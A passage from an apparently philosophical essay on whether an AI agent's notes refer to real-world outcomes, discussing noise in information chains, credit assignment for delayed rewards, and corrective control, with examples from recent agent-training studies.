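Correction along the way can prevent much of the loss. Suppose that each person passes on the answer three times, making mistakes independently, and the next person believes whichever version came up more often. After 20 links, 0.45 bits would survive instead of 0.01. Asking only the last person in the chain to repeat the answer would help little, because what that person heard was already nearly useless. It would help more if the diner told the agent directly. With a 5% chance of a mistake, the agent would get 0.71 bits from that answer, however long the other chain was. Extra links therefore do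 little harm if each one is reliable or somebody corrects its mistakes.

Noise affects training differently, because training can combine many runs. Suppose developers reward the agent whenever a "yes" arrives. The chance of a reward is then higher by 0.9ⁿ when there was a table than when there wasn't, which is 59 percentage points after five links and 12 after 20. As with an unreliable checker, any advantage above zero should eventually lead training to favour the states that get tables, but this may take many runs. A common test of whether a difference is more than chance is whether it is at least twice its standard error. For the difference in rewards to pass this test, developers would need roughly four runs with a table and four without after five links, about 130 of each after 20, and nearly three billion of each after 100.

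So a noisy chain could help give a state the function of tracking tables while providing the agent with almost no information about tonight's table. The reward would also depend directly on the "yes", as it did on the diner's report in the 1,000 bookings, so we would need a further reason to say the state was about the table.

### Outcomes that arrive weeks later

An outcome can't select a state unless training credits the steps that the state influenced. Deciding which steps to credit is known as the credit assignment problem, and *GraphHCA* (2026) points out that it gets harder as an agent's runs get longer. If an agent takes 40 steps a day and a diner complains three weeks after the booking, there are 840 steps to choose from. Picking out one of them takes almost 10 bits, and the answer to "Did the diner get a table?" gives at most one bit.

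If the diner also gives the restaurant's name and the date, developers can look up the booking in the agent's log, and the delay does little harm. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses stored records in this way to train agents to forecast real events. Each evening the agent searches the web and estimates the probability of events due to be settled the next day, such as the highest temperature in Dallas being 84–85°F. The software stores the whole run, and the following evening it looks up what happened, works out a reward and trains the model on the stored run. If the agent's estimate was p, the reward is −(p − 1)² if the event happened and −p² if it didn't. An estimate of 0.7 gets a reward of −0.09 if the event happened and −0.49 if it didn't.

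Three small open models generally became more accurate over eight days of this training. *Future-as-Label* (2026) also reports better forecasts from training on real events that resolve later. But FutureWorld's software discarded about 36% of the questions because they had no available answer at the scheduled time. On the same schedule, a booking agent would never learn from a Monday booking for a Saturday dinner. Credit was also easier to assign than for a booking, because the agents only predicted events and did not cause them.

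*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) studies agents whose actions affect later outcomes. In its simulation, an agent buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over a 90-day quarter, starting each morning with a new conversation and its own notes. If it delivers too little to a restaurant, the restaurant orders less in the following weeks. The agent can prevent this by paying for emergency supplies. It never sees some effects of its actions. For example, when the shelves are empty, the sales records don't show what walk-in customers would have bought.

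In 323 quarters, run by nine models, restaurants reacted to short deliveries. In 69 of these (21.4%), the agent wrote that orders were falling because of its own shortfalls. It also protected all six of its regular customers within three days in only 12 quarters (3.7% of the 323). The other agents didn't all leave their customers exposed, since some had already protected most of them in the first two weeks. But one agent blamed outside demand on day 33 and didn't start protecting its customers until day 71. Another identified the cause correctly because it had protected two customers on day 2 and left four exposed. On day 10 it compared them, saw that the four had cut their orders by about half, and protected them that morning.

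Bansal and colleagues also trained an open model, using a method that makes it easier to assign credit to actions. They restored the simulation to a morning late in the quarter and had the model finish the quarter from there four times. All four attempts had the same past and the same future luck, so differences in profit came from the model's actions from then on. An attempt earned a reward if it made more profit than an earlier run by another model. In 8 of 16 cases, either all four attempts earned the reward or none did, so the model learned nothing from that morning.

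In a new simulated business, the trained model withdrew customers' protection about once a quarter, compared with 5.8 times for the untrained model. Its profit was $1,489 higher, but with a standard error of $1,133, this could be chance. The method also depends on repeating the same weeks, and a real restaurant can't run the same evening four times.

Even in a simulation, this method gives the same credit to every step of a run, including any mistakes in a profitable one. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for whole runs with credit for single steps. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the model looks back on a successful run and judges which steps mattered. This may be a good way to train agents, but it complicates the historical theory, because the states that survive depend partly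 on what the model already believes caused the success. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of such methods, reports that researchers have tested them on runs of 5 to 30 turns, and that assigning credit remains largely unsolved when the outcome is uncertain or may never arrive.

### Correction now and correction in the past

The wedding agent may be unable to find out whether the wine reached the tables. Reynolds (2026) argues in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that a system can refer to things despite this kind of isolation. He calls an output answerable to a target, such as a table, if a mismatch between the two can affect whether the system produces, accepts or withdraws the output.

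Answerability is derivative when it comes from corrections that people made before or during training. For example, people have corrected many false statements about restaurants, and a model trained on their writing may inherit the results. A causal link to the text isn't enough for answerability, because a model could also inherit patterns from propaganda that its writers corrected to please an audience or a party. Answerability is live when a new mismatch can affect what the system does now, as when a waiter phones the agent to say that the table is no longer available.

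Reynolds also defines a stronger notion, corrective control, which requires five things of the system as a whole. For the booking agent, they would be:

1. **Target access:** changes at the table can reach the agent.
2. **Detectability:** the agent can register that the news conflicts with its note.
3. **Independence:** the source of the news doesn't just repeat the original mistake, as staff reading the same faulty record would.
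4. **Attribution:** the agent can tell specifically enough what is wrong to respond to it.
5. **Effective uptake:** the agent can put things right in time, perhaps by finding another restaurant before 7 pm.

The system needs at least a little of each, and each comes in degrees. A complaint the next morning is too late to save the dinner, but the agent can still withdraw its claim that there was a table. The simulated buyers seem to have failed at uptake, since they wrote down why orders were falling and then did nothing. Reynolds describes a comparable case, in which a thermometer's monitor correctly reports a fault but people ignore every alert.

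Training against a checker can provide corrective control, but only during training and only over what the checker covers. As Reynolds points out, a model that learned arithmetic this way still can't determine whether today's figure is right.

His main claim is that reference and corrective control are separate achievements. He uses Mandelkern and Linzen's example of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory-deprivation chamber and knows the world only through a text screen. Izzy's words can refer because of the people who used them before him, but he can't look beyond the screen to check whether what he reads is true. The claim seems right in ordinary cases too. A sailor who puts a message in a bottle can refer to her captain, although no reply will ever reach her.

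Even on a theory like Buckner's, where a speaker's readiness to correct herself helps to fix what her words are about, the sailor could be ready to correct her message if no correction ever came. So a lack of correction threatens content mainly during training, when it limits what training can select. After release, it mainly affects how often the agent is right. If the agent's word "table" already refers to tables, then "You have a table at 7 pm" is false on the overbooked evening, even if nobody ever tells the agent.

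### Threshold or degrees?

If noise can gradually weaken the connection between a note and a table, perhaps reference also fades gradually. Rhee's account of reference in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) fits this idea. Rhee treats referring to something as having a profile, a set of connected abilities, rather than as a single hook between a word and a thing. The profile for Paris includes abilities such as identifying the city in different conversations, telling it apart from Paris, Texas, and accepting correction about it. Two people's profiles for Paris may differ a great deal, but they can talk about the city if the profiles overlap enough. Rhee thinks that language models may inherit parts of such profiles from human writing, without the memories and perceptions that people have.

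Rhee doesn't claim that reference comes in degrees, but profiles can be more or less complete. An agent that has only a booking code has a very incomplete profile of tonight's table. One that knows the table is by the window, can ask a waiter about it and would accept that it has gone has a much more complete profile. The best argument that reference comes in degrees is that there seems to be nowhere to draw a line between such profiles. In the chain with 5% errors, the remaining information falls from 0.27 bits after five links to 0.21 after six, and it would be arbitrary to say that reference stops at the sixth.

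The best argument for a threshold is that a report has to be about something definite before it can be true or false. Luke's profile of Peano consists of one false sentence, but that sentence is still entirely about Peano. A smudged address makes a letter less likely to arrive, but it doesn't change which house the sender meant. Similarly, noise could make an agent's report less reliable without making it less about the table.

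A supporter of degrees could reply that if nothing in the agent's training or behaviour distinguishes the record from the table, its note might be partly about each, and completely true only when both exist. The note would then be partly true on the overbooked evening. That may be the best description of a state that only makes the agent stop searching, but it sounds wrong for the sentence "You have a table at 7 pm", which a diner with nowhere to sit would call false.

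Reliability, answerability and how clearly a state is about one thing rather than another therefore seem to come in degrees, while what a sentence claims seems to depend on meeting a threshold. So an agent's note reading "wine ordered for the wedding" can be about wine that nobody has shipped yet, provided that the agent's words for wine and the wedding already refer. A longer and noisier causal chain would make the note a less reliable guide to whether the guests will have wine.
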